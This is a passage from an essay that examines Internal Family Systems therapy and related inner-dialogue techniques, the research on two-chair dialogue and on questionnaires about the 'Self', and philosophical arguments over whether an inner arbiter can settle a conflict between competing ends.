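She also moderates by enforcing the turns and giving extra help to the side she likes less. This role is easier to fill than the Self's, because a moderator need not be calm or compassionate and may even prefer one side, as long as she notices and corrects for it. Any decision has to come out of the exchange, so she only mediates. But the exercise has no separate step for a painful memory, which may be why Sotala and his friends ran into trouble when they used it on emotional subjects.

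According to the chapter, the technique has no formal research behind it. Some of the most useful evidence against it comes from Anna Salamon, who developed it. In *Comment reply*, a post about what went wrong at CFAR, she guesses that the exercise often let people's verbal reasoning overpower less verbal parts of their minds, even when the verbal reasoning was mistaken. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out. He went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later.

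Salamon has several similar stories. She came to believe that people often used the exercise to convince themselves of things they had some other motive for believing. Her own motives were mixed too. She had given the exercise a prominent place in some workshops partly because it so often persuaded people to take the risks of AI seriously.

Sabien, who kept teaching an older version, replied in the comments on *Internal Double Crux* that nobody had reported this problem to him in a dozen or so classes of about 30 people. That is mildly reassuring, but Bob would not have reported a problem either, at least not for the first year, because he left the session in agreement with himself. He was wrong about what the work would do to him.

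### Experiments on people who could not decide

Nobody can tell from a handful of stories how often this happens, or whether inner dialogue helps people choose. The closest controlled experiments are on *two-chair dialogue*, which developed from Perls's empty-chair work. The client speaks as one side of the conflict, then moves to another chair and answers as the other side. Leslie Greenberg, who later helped propose the reconsolidation account, ran several of the early studies.

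Greenberg and Webster (1982), in *Resolving decisional conflict by Gestalt two-chair dialogue*, studied 31 people who were torn over a decision and attended up to six weekly sessions. They looked for a sequence in which one side criticised, the other expressed its feelings and wants, and the critic then softened. In Ruth's case, the voice that calls her lazy might eventually admit that it is worried about her. In the thesis behind the paper, *The resolution of decisional conflict*, Webster counted 13 "resolvers" who showed the whole sequence and 18 people who did not. The resolvers ended up less undecided and less anxious, and reported more change in their behaviour. They were still less undecided a month later.

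Greenberg and Webster's result fits the IFS idea that inner critics can change, but it doesn't show that the critic's softening produced the decision, because they compared people whose sessions had gone well with people whose sessions had not. A client who had nearly made up her mind may have found it easier to stop criticising herself.

In *Differential effects of the Gestalt two-chair intervention and problem solving*, Clarke and Greenberg (1986) ran a stronger test, randomly assigning 48 people to two sessions of two-chair dialogue, two sessions of problem-solving counselling, or a waiting list. Two-chair dialogue reduced indecision more than problem solving or waiting did. Both kinds of counselling moved people further through the stages of making a decision than waiting did. The indecision result is the best evidence that speaking as each side of a conflict can do more than reasoning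 about it, though the groups averaged only 16 people.

Moore (2004) wrote in *Gestalt Therapy* that recent research suggested the method was superior to other treatments for several problems, including conflicts over decisions, but the next trial did not support this.

Trachsel, Ferrari and Grosse Holtforth (2012), in *Resolving Partnership Ambivalence*, recruited 50 people in Switzerland who could not decide whether to leave their partners. Half had two sessions built around two-chair dialogue, and the others had two built around a "decision cube", a diagram in which they listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option. On a seven-point scale, average ambivalence fell from 5.30 to 3.96 over four months in the two-chair group and from 5.24 to 3.58 in the cube group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

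The two-chair sessions stirred up more emotion than the cube, according to the clients, the psychologists and the observers who rated the videos. But the clients were no clearer about their motives and feelings than those who had filled in the cube. The cube also worked better among the 22 people who had been undecided for more than a year, although Trachsel and colleagues had expected dialogue to be especially useful for people who had been torn for a long time.

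This result calls for caution because the psychologists had only a half-day of training, the trial was large enough to detect only a large difference between the methods, and the finding about long-standing ambivalence came from an analysis that Trachsel and colleagues added afterwards. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time. Still, if inner dialogue is what resolves the conflict, a method that depends on it ought to work noticeably better than a list of pros and cons, and in this trial it did not.

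Later research has mostly studied chairs as a treatment for psychological problems rather than as a help with difficult choices. In *The Efficacy of Chairwork Interventions*, Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás (2026) reviewed 22 randomised trials of therapies that use chairs in this way and judged the results promising. The conditions they list are mainly disorders and old injuries, such as depression, social anxiety and childhood trauma.

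Four months after the Swiss sessions, 13 people had left their partners and 36 had not. The questionnaire measured how torn they felt but did not assess whether they had chosen well.

### Outdated fears and competing ends

The *Internal Double Crux* chapter starts from the premise that when a person's beliefs or desires contradict each other, at least one of the models of the world behind them must be wrong or incomplete. This is true of beliefs, because "the firm will humiliate me" and "the firm will not humiliate me" can't both be right, but it is not always true of desires. Someone can want to spend the evening running and also want to spend it resting, and be right about what each would do for her.

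Ruth's trouble with the form, as described so far, is a *conflict of belief*. A prediction of humiliation holds her back, and if she learns that the prediction is false, the conflict loses its basis. IFS and Internal Double Crux are well suited to a case like this, provided that what she learns is true.

One of Ngo's own examples is harder. A person is torn between giving more to charity and spending more on holidays with friends. Ngo suggests that the wish to give may come partly from a fear of seeming selfish, and the wish to travel partly from a fear of not seeming cool enough. Suppose a few good sessions remove both fears. She has £1,000 to spend, and she knows what the charity would do with it and what the week away would be like. She still wants sick children to get treatment and still misses her friends. Neither wish depends on a mistake, so this is a *conflict of ends*. More evidence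 about the consequences won't settle it because she already knows what they would be.

The sessions would still have been worthwhile. She would no longer be giving money to look generous, and she might find that she wants a cheaper holiday than she thought. But she would have to divide the £1,000, and the eight steps don't include a way to decide whether the charity should get £900 or £100.

Many real conflicts are probably a mixture of the two kinds, and a session can't reliably separate them. If the conflict survives, the person may have competing ends, or she may have a fear that nobody has found. If it disappears, she may have corrected a false belief, or she may have overruled the part of herself that was worse at arguing, as Bob seems to have done.

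Asking Ruth what she learned would be more informative. If she can name something, such as that the firm turns people down with a short, polite letter, she or a friend can check it. If she can report only that her reluctance has gone, she may have corrected a mistake or stopped noticing a good reason to stay.

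## What the Self is said to be, and what has been measured

Ruth could not question her manager part until her irritation with it gave way to curiosity. IFS therapists explain this change by saying her Self had come forward. The template claim depends on this explanation, or something like it, being true, because it assumes Ruth can take a standpoint that belongs to none of the parts in conflict.

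Schwartz says the Self is inborn as well as universal and undamaged, so therapy uncovers it rather than builds it. *Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model* (Schwartz, 2001) lists eight qualities of the Self: calmness, clarity, curiosity, compassion, confidence, courage, creativity and connectedness. Schwartz arrived at the list after some twenty years of practice, by sifting through adjectives for what he had seen in clients and noticing that the best ones kept beginning with C. This makes the list easy to remember, but it is a poor way to find out which qualities belong together.

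Schwartz gives some of the words for the Self's qualities a special meaning. He uses "clarity" to mean seeing a situation without distortion from extreme beliefs and emotions. His example is a man who has lost his axe and thinks the neighbour's son walks like a thief. When the axe turns up, the boy seems to walk like any other child. Schwartz distinguishes compassion from empathy because a compassionate person also knows that the sufferer has a Self that can relieve the suffering. His definition of compassion therefore assumes that everyone has a Self.

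In the book, Schwartz extends his claims beyond therapy, writing that a Self-led person does the right thing without needing moral or legal rules to prompt them. He adds that very few people are Self-led all the time and that he often falls well short himself.

### How anyone knows that no part is left

A client who unblends from one part after another has to know when to stop. Schwartz took Cora's calm gratitude towards her pessimistic voice as a sign of her Self. If she had still been angry, he would have looked for another angry part.

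IFS therapists conclude that no part is left when the client shows the eight qualities, which include calm and compassion, so it is no discovery that people with no part left are calm and compassionate. Suppose Ruth lets everything settle and still feels, serenely, contempt for the way the firm treats applicants. An IFS therapist would look for a contemptuous part. There may be one, but the procedure has no way to show that there isn't.

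A client can also stop too early, mistaking a part for the Self. According to internalfamilysystems.pt's *Befriending Self-like Parts with Mariel Pastor*, Schwartz's 2020 textbook describes this "Self-like part" as a manager that often looks like the client at his current age. Schwartz says such parts probably confuse beginners more often than anything else. The interviewer, Aníbal Henriques, says IFS authors have written little about them and have used the term only fairly recently.

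Ruth might hear a calm, adult voice telling her it would be kinder to herself to wait for a more suitable job. This could be the Self, or it could be the manager that has kept her away from the form for weeks, now speaking more politely. Schwartz describes Self-led people as having no agenda, so she could ask whether the voice wants a particular outcome, but a manager could answer no even if it did. If she tries to judge the voice from another standpoint, she will face the same doubt about that standpoint.

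### What the word might refer to

Schwartz explains the Self in spiritual terms. In the 2001 book he calls it the soul that religious traditions talk about, and he treats Buddha Nature, the Hindu Atman and the Quakers' Inner Light as names for the same thing. Some of this agreement comes from how he interprets the traditions' terms. For example, he takes "no-self" to mean "no parts".

Schwartz's better argument that the Self is inborn comes from clients with terrible childhoods. Some had never been held or comforted, yet once their parts stepped back they showed a steadiness he had not expected. He concluded that they could not have learned it from the people who raised them and must have been born with it. But a neglected child may still learn kindness from a grandmother, a teacher or a novel. Even if the capacity is inborn, that doesn't make it a soul, since eyesight is inborn too.

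Sotala readily accepted the idea of subagents but doubted the Self, because he expected "subagents all the way down", with no reason to call any one of them the true self. He came to think that the Self is a condition of the whole mind in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. In his robot model, a protector's alarm overrides normal thinking because being open and curious then seems dangerous. When no override is active, the mind returns to its default. Sotala cites Fredrickson's 1998 proposal that positive emotions lead people to play, explore and enjoy company, which builds skills and friendships they may need later. A mind that detects no threat is free to do this. On this account, trauma lengthens the list of situations that the mind treats as unsafe but doesn't damage the Self.

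This explains calm and curiosity better than it explains compassion, since a person with nothing to fear might be cheerful and indifferent to others. It also gives Ruth's calm opinion modest authority, because she would have reached it without any one fear drowning out the rest. That is a good condition for thinking, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer. Sotala himself says that blending with an angry or sad part is sometimes right.

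Schema therapy, developed by the psychologist Jeffrey Young, includes a figure much like the Self but treats it as something patients have to learn. Schema therapists describe people as moving between "modes", which are temporary states of feeling, thinking and acting. One of these is the "healthy adult", which Yakın and Arntz (2023), in *Understanding the reparative effects of schema modes*, describe as a compassionate state in which a person deals well with reality. The healthy adult cares for a person's "child modes", which carry hurt and fragile feelings, much as the Self cares for exiles. *Multidimensional Healthy Adult Scale* explains that the therapist begins by acting in some ways as a parent, and the patient gradually takes over the job by following the therapist's example. If the Self is a learned capacity of this kind, Ruth's calm opinion reflects her education, and its quality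 depends on what she was taught.

IFS and schema therapy can differ little in practice. Fitzgerald and Barton (2021), in *Self-Qualities and Self-Leadership as Pathways Linking Childhood Maltreatment to Depression*, explain that in IFS theory the Self needs no cultivation, and that when traumatised clients cannot reach it, the therapist offers compassion as a "surrogate Self" until the client's own emerges. A schema therapist could describe the same session as teaching.

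The therapist's questions may lead the client into the role of the Self, which is the possibility least flattering to IFS. In Psychotherapy Networker, Schwartz describes a first session with Margie, who had been anorexic for 19 years. He asked how she felt towards the eating disorder, and she said she was angry. He had her ask the anger to step back, then a part that was tired of fighting, then a part that was confused. When he asked again how she felt towards the disorder, she said in a compassionate voice, "Like I want to help it." Schwartz took this as the arrival of her Self.

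Schwartz says he never has to ask clients to feel compassion, and he did not ask Margie to. But a therapist can lead clients to an answer without asking for it, as a teacher does by saying "are you sure?" after every wrong one. Schwartz also reports that clients reach the Self faster when he is Self-led, and he compares his own Self to a tuning fork that awakens theirs. The same pattern would also appear if clients were picking up his manner. In that case, Ruth's calm opinion may owe a good deal to her therapist's idea of how a wise person sounds.

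These explanations lead to different expectations, but the spiritual one is hard to test because Schwartz can always say that a part is still blocking the Self.

| What the Self is | When its qualities should appear | After a childhood of neglect | If the therapist kept asking until the client was stern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spiritual essence | As soon as the last part steps back | Intact, but harder to reach | Compassion should still break through |
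| A balance of votes (Sotala) | Whenever the person feels safe, even if nobody mentions parts | Intact, but more situations set off alarms | Clients should be calm and open when at ease, whatever the therapist wants |
| A learned capacity | Gradually, with practice and a good example | Weaker until someone teaches it | Clients should slowly become sterner |
| A role the therapist supplies | Once the client senses what the therapist is waiting for | Much the same as in anyone else | Clients should soon report a stern Self |

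### Questionnaires about the Self

Lia DeLand developed the main questionnaire with Schwartz. According to the IFS Institute's *IFS Scale*, it has 57 statements, and people rate how often each applies to them on a five-point scale. Eight subscales cover common kinds of part, such as anxious, raging and self-critical ones, and another measures access to the Self. DeLand based the norms on 1,174 people from the United States and Canada. She recruited many of them through counselling clinics and support groups for survivors of abuse, and 46% said they had been through more trauma than most people.

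The Self subscale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, usually from 0 to 1, so 0.93 is high. It doesn't show what the items measure, since ten rewordings of "are you happy?" would also get a high alpha.

The IFS Institute reports that in a factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, the Self was a separate dimension and not simply the reverse of the parts. This is weak evidence that the Self is a separate entity, because answers to pleasant and unpleasant items often form separate clusters whatever the subject. The Self items describe pleasant states such as feeling peaceful and joyful, while the parts subscales are largely about fear, rage and shame. The result is therefore also weak evidence against Sotala's view that the Self consists only in no part being dominant, which implies that Self scores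 should be roughly the reverse of the parts scores.

The Self items fall into two groups. "Self-Qualities" covers feelings such as calm, confidence and connection. "Self-Leadership" covers regaining one's balance when hurt or stressed, including the ability to resolve inner conflicts, so it is the measure most relevant to the template claim.

Fitzgerald and Barton surveyed 183 people in relationships, mostly students and 92% women, using a 25-item Self scale also by DeLand. Both subscales were again very consistent, with alphas of 0.957 for Self-Qualities and 0.936 for Self-Leadership. People who reported more maltreatment in childhood had somewhat lower Self-Qualities, and people with higher Self-Qualities were less depressed. Self-Leadership was not significantly linked to maltreatment, depression or relationship quality.

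Fitzgerald and Barton suggest that maltreatment makes the qualities of the Self harder to access, while a schema therapist would say it stops people from developing them. The survey can't be used to tell which is right, because a person with a hidden Self and a person with an undeveloped one would give the same answers. The link with depression is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who often feels joyful, worthy and at peace is, for that reason alone, unlikely to be depressed. Questionnaires on mindfulness, anxiety and emotional control, together with maltreatment and basic demographics, accounted for 47% of the variation in Self-Qualities, so the scale measures much that was already known by other names.

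The result for Self-Leadership is harder to interpret because Fitzgerald (2021), in *Cool, Calm, and Collected*, found it associated with every outcome studied, including anxiety, depression, sleep and relationship quality. The survey with Barton also measured Self-Qualities and controlled for anxiety, mindfulness and emotional control. Perhaps Self-Leadership predicts little once a researcher accounts for how calm and content people already are.

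### Thirty patients in a clinic

In November 2026, Ally and colleagues published a study of how IFS might relieve post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Thirty patients at a community clinic enrolled in a 16-week online group programme with six to eight individual sessions. Four withdrew before it began because of scheduling conflicts, two more dropped out of contact, and 24 finished. The study had no control group.

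The patients filled in a checklist of PTSD symptoms and eight questionnaires about possible mechanisms before the programme and two weeks after the last group session. Because there were so few patients and so many scores, Ally and colleagues combined the questionnaires using factor analysis of the answers from before treatment. Two factors accounted for 60% of the variance. One, which they named *compassionate awareness*, consists of self-compassion and *decentering* (seeing thoughts as passing events and not as facts about oneself). The other combines self-critical rumination with difficulty controlling emotions.

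After the programme, compassionate awareness rose by 1.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 2.03). The self-critical factor fell by 1.02 (0.11 to 1.93 in the paper's text, slightly narrower in its results table). PTSD symptoms fell by 0.63 (0.28 to 1.06). Based on the spread of starting scores, which averaged 38, that is a drop of about 9 points on an 80-point checklist.

Patients who gained more compassionate awareness also tended to lose more PTSD symptoms. The correlation was −0.47 after allowing for changes in the self-critical factor (interval −0.74 to −0.13), so the true link could be strong or slight. The self-critical factor had a correlation of 0.42 with the change in symptoms (interval 0.06 to 0.70). The two factors had such a strong negative correlation with each other (−0.77) that they may largely reflect a single change. Ally and colleagues attribute this correlation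 partly to overlap between the questionnaires.

People often start treatment when they are at their worst, so some of these patients would probably have improved anyway. The correlation also doesn't show which change came first. Compassion may have reduced the symptoms, or patients may have found it easier to be kind to themselves once the nightmares stopped.

One result fits badly with the idea that compassion caused most of the improvement. Patients with worse PTSD at the start gained much less compassionate awareness, but there was no sign that their PTSD symptoms improved less. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that someone whose PTSD was one standard deviation worse than average gained only about 0.1 in compassionate awareness, against 1.2 for the average patient. Ally and colleagues suggest that badly traumatised people may find it hard to report good qualities in themselves,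 or may need more than 16 weeks to become more compassionate. If they did need more time, something other than compassion must have been reducing their symptoms.

The study also bears on Schwartz's list of eight qualities, although Ally and colleagues did not set out to test it. One of the eight questionnaires measured curiosity towards one's present experience, which Schwartz treats as central to the approach. Curiosity did not load strongly enough on either factor to count as part of it. If the eight qualities are facets of one thing, curiosity should correlate with compassion. Thirty people are far too few to settle this, and an IFS therapist could reply that the participants' parts were still obscuring the Self before treatment.

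### Telling the explanations apart

Ally and colleagues did not measure the Self directly. They acknowledge that their questionnaires were developed for mindfulness-based treatments, not for what is supposed to happen in unblending. Self-compassion and decentering are reasonable stand-ins, but anyone would expect both to rise, whatever the Self is. The patients may have uncovered an inborn compassion, as Schwartz would say, or their alarms may have quietened and they stopped treating each fearful thought as an emergency, as Sotala would say. They may also have practised a skill for four months, or learned from their therapists that they should talk about parts kindly and from a slight distance, and then described themselves the same way on the forms.

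The healthy adult mode in schema therapy is associated with much the same scores. In *Schema modes and their associations with emotion regulation, mindfulness, and self-compassion*, a study of patients with personality disorders, healthy modes were strongly associated with acting with awareness and not judging one's inner experience. *Positive constructs in schema therapy* (2026), a review of 47 publications, found a strong relationship between the healthy adult and well-being. It also concluded that the concept needs clarifying and that evidence for treatments built on such positive modes is lacking.

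A better test would vary when the therapist stops asking questions. Researchers could recruit people who have never heard of IFS and have a minor inner conflict, and randomly assign them to three versions of unblending. In one, the therapist keeps asking "how do you feel towards it now?" until the answer is compassionate. In another, the therapist stops at an answer that is firm and fair but not warm. In the last, the therapist stops after five questions, whatever the answer. Raters who did not know which version each participant had received would then score how the participants spoke. If compassion emerged in all three, it would be hard to argue that it comes from the therapist. If people in the firm-but-fair group said that this was who they really were, similar reports from Schwartz's clients would seem much weaker evidence of a soul.

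Testing Sotala's explanation requires a different comparison. If it is right, an hour with a trusted friend should produce much the same calm and curiosity as an hour of unblending, provided the person feels equally safe in both.

The sudden appearance of the Self, which impresses Schwartz, is compatible with a learned capacity that fear had been blocking. A skill learned from nothing should take longer to appear, but a good swimmer who panics in deep water can swim perfectly well again as soon as she calms down.

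Schwartz's account of the Self as a soul and Sotala's account of it as a balance of votes would be the hardest to tell apart, since both men expect good things when the parts step back. They would disagree about someone who was entirely at ease but still cold. Sotala could accept that coldness was the person's default, whereas Schwartz would have to say that a part was still active. To test that claim, IFS therapists would need to agree beforehand on a sign of an active part other than the absence of one of the eight qualities. A racing heart or an urge to change the subject might work.

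The most useful measurement for Ruth would be of what people decide. She could reach the Self with one therapist in March and another in April, without telling the second what she had concluded, and say each time whether she wanted the job. If her answer changed even though she had learned nothing new about the job, she would have reason to doubt that she had consulted the same Self twice.

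## Whether an arbiter can stand above the drives it judges

If Ruth gave both therapists the same answer, she would have some reason to think she had consulted the same Self twice. She would not yet have a reason to obey it, since a stubborn fear would also lead her to the same answer in March and in April. The template claim holds only if the Self's answer has authority over the conflicting wishes.

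Ruth's case is easier than Daniel's because much of her trouble comes from a fear that may be mistaken. Daniel is a midwife and the only child of a father with Parkinson's disease. A hospital in Sierra Leone has offered him a three-year post training midwives, which he has wanted to do since he qualified. He has questioned his father's doctors and spent a month at the hospital in Sierra Leone. After a year of IFS, neither he nor his therapist can find an exile behind his wish to go or his wish to stay. He loves his father and believes in the work. If every part stepped back and Daniel did reach the Self, what could it tell him?

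### The dilemma in steps

The case against an inner arbiter runs as follows.

1. To settle a conflict of ends, an arbiter has to rank the ends, because the facts alone do not rank them.
2. The Self either has preferences between the ends or has none.
3. If it has preferences, it is one more party with a vote, and something has to show why its vote should outweigh the others.
4. A further standpoint above the Self cannot show this, because the same question would arise about that standpoint.
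5. If the Self has no preferences, it cannot rank the ends.
6. So the Self does not gain authority over a conflict of ends just by being distinct from the parts. Either it cannot settle the conflict, or its authority comes from somewhere else.

Schwartz describes the Self in ways that fit both sides of the dilemma. He says that Self-led people have no agenda, which suggests the Self has no preferences, but he also says that they do the right thing without needing rules, which suggests it has very good ones. If Daniel's Self tells him to stay, he can ask why that should count for more than his wish to go. If it only regards both wishes kindly, he will feel better but still not know whether to accept the post.

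The argument leaves open that the Self's authority has some other source. Philosophers have been proposing sources for an inner ruler's authority since Plato.

### Plato's ruler has tastes of its own

In the *Republic*, Plato starts from a thirsty man who refuses to drink. He argues that the same part of a person cannot both seek and reject the same thing at the same time, so whatever holds the man back must be different from his thirst. He goes on to divide the soul into reason, appetite and "spirit", the part that gets angry. He thinks reason ought to rule because it is wise and exercises "forethought in behalf of the entire soul".

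This sounds much like the Self, which is supposed to care for every part. But Plato is readier than Schwartz to use force. According to *Reason in Plato's Psychology*, the just person's soul is well ordered partly because appetite is suppressed, and Schwartz would expect suppression to backfire. Reason's rule also can't be justified on the grounds that only reason thinks. Bobonich argues in *Agency in Plato's Republic* that even Plato's appetite can work out the means to an end.

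There is good reason to prefer a ruler that cares for the whole soul. This would count against letting Daniel's guilt decide, because guilt concerns only part of his life. But his vocation and his love for his father both belong to the whole that the ruler is supposed to care for, so he still has to find out how much of one to give up for the other.

Plato offers another justification for the arbiter's authority in Book IX of *The Republic*, where reason has its own desire and its own pleasure, that of learning the truth. Lovers of money, honour and wisdom each praise their own way of life, so Plato asks who is fit to judge between them. He chooses the lover of wisdom, who has known the other pleasures since childhood, while the money-maker has probably never tasted the pleasure of learning. The lover of wisdom is also the one skilled in reasoning. He therefore "speaks with authority when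 he approves of his own life".

Plato's judge is also a contestant, which need not disqualify him, since someone who has tried two things usually knows more about them than someone who has tried one. But a philosopher who enjoyed praise as a boy may have little idea what honour means to a person who has built a life on it. Daniel can't meet Plato's standard of having tried both options. He has learned something about the work from a month at the hospital, but he can't spend three years there and then spend the same three years with his father.

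### Nietzsche's suspicion

In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche (1886) denies that any arbiter stands above the drives. In section 117 he writes that the will to overcome one emotion is in the end only the will of another emotion, or of several others. He adds in section 158 that reason and conscience give in to our strongest drive. If Daniel decides to master his guilt and go, Nietzsche would look for another drive behind the decision, such as ambition or boredom.

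IFS therapists already think like this most of the time, as when Ruth's therapist traced her irritation with her manager to her critic. They make an exception only for the Self. Nietzsche's remark means that Schwartz has to justify this exception, but it is an aphorism without an argument, so it doesn't prove the exception false.

It also concerns the source of a decision, not its quality. Daniel's resolve could consist entirely of emotions and still be right. Nietzsche also allows that *several* emotions may be behind it, which is compatible with Sotala's reading of the Self as a state in which no one drive dominates. A decision that most of Daniel's concerns support is likely to suit him better than one he makes in panic, but it would still come from his drives and not from an arbiter above them.

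### Wanting one wish to win

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes how a person can take sides in an inner conflict without a separate judge. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and be rid of others. Frankfurt imagines two addicts, neither of whom can resist a drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. The other, a "wanton", does not care which of his desires wins. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will, because he had sided with his other desire.

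Daniel might likewise side with his wish to go because he wants to be someone who acts on his convictions. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, and that adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Daniel also wants to be a son whose love for his father comes first, so he now has four desires instead of two, and he can be as torn between the higher pair as between the lower. He will have the same trouble if he looks for a third-order desire to choose between them.

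Frankfurt saw that the series could go on forever. He answers that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one desire, after which no further question remains for him. Watson replies that refusing to continue the series is itself arbitrary. The philosopher Greenspan describes Frankfurt's idea of "wholeheartedness" as another way of stopping the regress, by requiring a clear commitment at the upper level. But Daniel is not wholehearted, and telling him that the conflict will end once he is fully committed does not help him decide what to commit to.

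Frankfurt was explaining what it is to have a free will, not which desires should prevail. He says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. His theory may explain how Daniel could make a decision his own, but it doesn't show whether the decision is justified.

Watson's objection also applies to IFS, because the question "how do you feel towards that part?" is about one's attitude to one's own motives. Compassion for a part is one more attitude, and attributing it to the Self does not show that it should prevail. Watson also points out that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which desire they want to prevail. Daniel could spend an hour exploring his wish to go abroad without learning whether the hospital needs him.

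### A judge who wants nothing

Schwartz might prefer to say that the Self wants nothing for itself. Watson contrasts two conceptions of practical reason. In the one he takes from Hume, reason works out what is true and which actions would lead to which results, but not what the results are worth. In Plato's, reason also ranks the results. A Self without preferences could reason only in the way Hume describes.

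That work is worth doing well. Suppose Daniel estimates that the training programme has a 70% chance of surviving if he goes and a 20% chance if he doesn't. His father has a 90% chance of living at home for the next three years if Daniel stays, and a 30% chance if he leaves. Let V be the value of the programme's survival and F the value of his father's staying at home. Leaving everything else aside, the two choices are worth:

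- going: 0.7V + 0.3F
- staying: 0.2V + 0.9F

Going is better if 0.5V > 0.6F, that is, if V > 1.2F. Daniel will probably make better estimates when he is calm and curious than when he is frightened. He may learn that a neighbour can help, which would raise the 30% and lower the threshold. But he cannot work out from even the most accurate estimates whether the programme matters 1.2 times as much as his father's staying at home, because that depends on how much he already cares about each.

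A Self without preferences could still decide between two claims by tossing a coin. But the toss is fair only if the claims are about equally strong, and judging that they are means starting to rank them.

Watson argues that a person can step back from some of his ends and principles only from the standpoint of others he still accepts. If he disowned all of them, he would have no point of view left to judge from, and Watson thinks he would also lose his identity as an agent. But an IFS client has to unblend from every part with a strong opinion. If Daniel's love for his father and his belief in the work are both parts, and both step back, it is hard to see why the Daniel who remains would care where he lives.

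An IFS therapist could answer that parts do not vanish when they step back, so the Self can still ask them what matters and why. This is reasonable, but it leaves the values with the parts, and the Self then needs some way to weigh what it hears.

### Authority that comes with an office

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) criticizes the *combat model* of inner conflict, in which reason and passion are two forces struggling for control of a person. If the stronger force simply wins, it is unclear how an action differs from a blush or a twitch. If the person instead chooses between the forces, Korsgaard asks who this person is, since she is neither reason nor passion, and on what principle she chooses. A person who chooses by weighing the merits of each has already sided with reason, because weighing merits is what reason does.

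Korsgaard finds a better picture, the *constitutional model*, in Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. In this model, the parts have different jobs, not just different strengths. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. The division holds even when there is no conflict, so a thirsty person who drinks has, in effect, said yes to the thirst.

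On this model, the Self's vote would outweigh a part's because deciding is the Self's role, however strong the part is. Korsgaard's example is a president who goes to war without the agreement of congress when the constitution requires it. He has usurped the role of congress, even if he wins the war. In the same way, if Daniel decided to go and a wave of guilt turned him back at the airport, the guilt would have usurped the role of the Self.

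Korsgaard defends this constitution on the grounds that a soul with parts, like a city, has to be unified before it can act at all, and that an action is fully Daniel's only if it comes from him as a whole. Plato adds something closer to consent when he says that all three parts of a temperate person agree that reason ought to rule. IFS therapists look for a similar agreement when they help parts to trust the Self's leadership. Human arbitrators often get their authority this way too, as when two firms agree in advance to accept a ruling. Consent seems to justify the Self's authority better than its calm manner does, but it matters how the parts came to give it. Plato's rulers obtain it through years of education, and a therapist who expects parts to trust the Self may obtain it by patient coaxing.

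An office settles who decides, but the arbiter also needs a standard to decide by. Korsgaard thinks the constitution supplies one, because a good action is one that a person chooses in a way that unifies her. This standard rules out some of Daniel's options, such as leaving while pretending to himself that his father is well. It doesn't obviously settle whether he should go or stay, since he could make either decision honestly and wholeheartedly.

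It is also unclear whether inner unity makes an action good. Korsgaard retells Socrates' argument that a gang of thieves must be fair to one another to rob anyone, so completely unjust people could achieve nothing. She admits that unjust people seem to achieve things all the time. The philosopher Fritz McDonald objects that her approach leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or irrational acts. If an action is most truly mine when it unifies me, the acts I am most ashamed of may hardly seem mine.

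### A mediator in place of an arbiter

The dilemma arises from assuming that an arbiter has to rank the ends. Schwartz could avoid it by saying that the Self mediates rather than arbitrates. A mediator between two neighbours doesn't need a view about where the fence should go, as long as they can agree on a place.

This fits much of what happens in a session, and it could do Daniel a lot of good. His wish to stay may turn out to be mostly about the last months of his father's life, and his wish to go may be mostly about getting the programme started. He might then ask the hospital for one year instead of three, which would let him act on both wishes without anyone having to decide which was worth more.

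The hospital may refuse. If mediation fails, the neighbours can go to court, but Daniel has no court to go to. If he is still undecided when the offer expires, he will stay at home. Failed mediation therefore favours his wish to stay, which can prevail by blocking any agreement.

Mediators also have more influence than the word suggests. They decide who speaks first, which offers to treat as reasonable and when to stop. An IFS therapist who ends the session once Daniel feels at peace favors whichever plan brings peace soonest. Staying may bring it quickly because it removes his guilt that evening, while the regret about the hospital could take years to develop.

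The mediator can also exclude some parties. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She gives the child's death no value at all, rather than a small positive value that other things outweigh. An IFS therapist would agree that the child must live, but would look for a good intention behind the urge, perhaps a longing for rest, and negotiate with that. This may be excellent therapy, but someone has judged that the negotiation should consider the longing for rest and not the drowning, and the parts did not reach that judgement by bargaining.

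### Whether the eight qualities take sides

The most promising reply is that the Self's eight qualities are conditions of good judgement, not ends. A judge should be sober and awake, but sobriety is not a reason to rule for either side. Similarly, calm and clarity might help Daniel see what he values without being further values for him to weigh. His existing values would determine the ranking, so the Self would not need any preferences.

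Watson's account of values gives this reply some support. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles he would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. He also warns that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. One of his examples, which could describe Daniel, is a man who feels bad at the thought of moving away from his family only because of his upbringing, and does not judge that he ought to stay. In a cool moment, Daniel could ask himself whether his reluctance is like that.

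The reply works only if the conditions are reasonably neutral. One rough test is whether people on both sides of a dispute would want the judge to meet them. Daniel's aunt thinks he should stay and his oldest friend thinks he should go. Both would want him to be rested, well informed and free of panic, so clarity and curiosity probably pass. Courage and confidence are more doubtful, because a bolder Daniel would be more likely to go, as his friend wants. Connectedness may favour the aunt, since Daniel sees his father every day and has not yet met the women he would train. If the eight qualities favour different choices, his answer may depend on which of them he feels most strongly that afternoon.

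The hardest case involves calm and compassion. Suppose a woman bled to death during Daniel's month at the hospital because officials had stolen the money for the blood bank. His fury is a large part of why he wants to go back. An IFS therapist would listen to the anger with respect and then ask it to step back. Daniel might well then feel some compassion for the officials.

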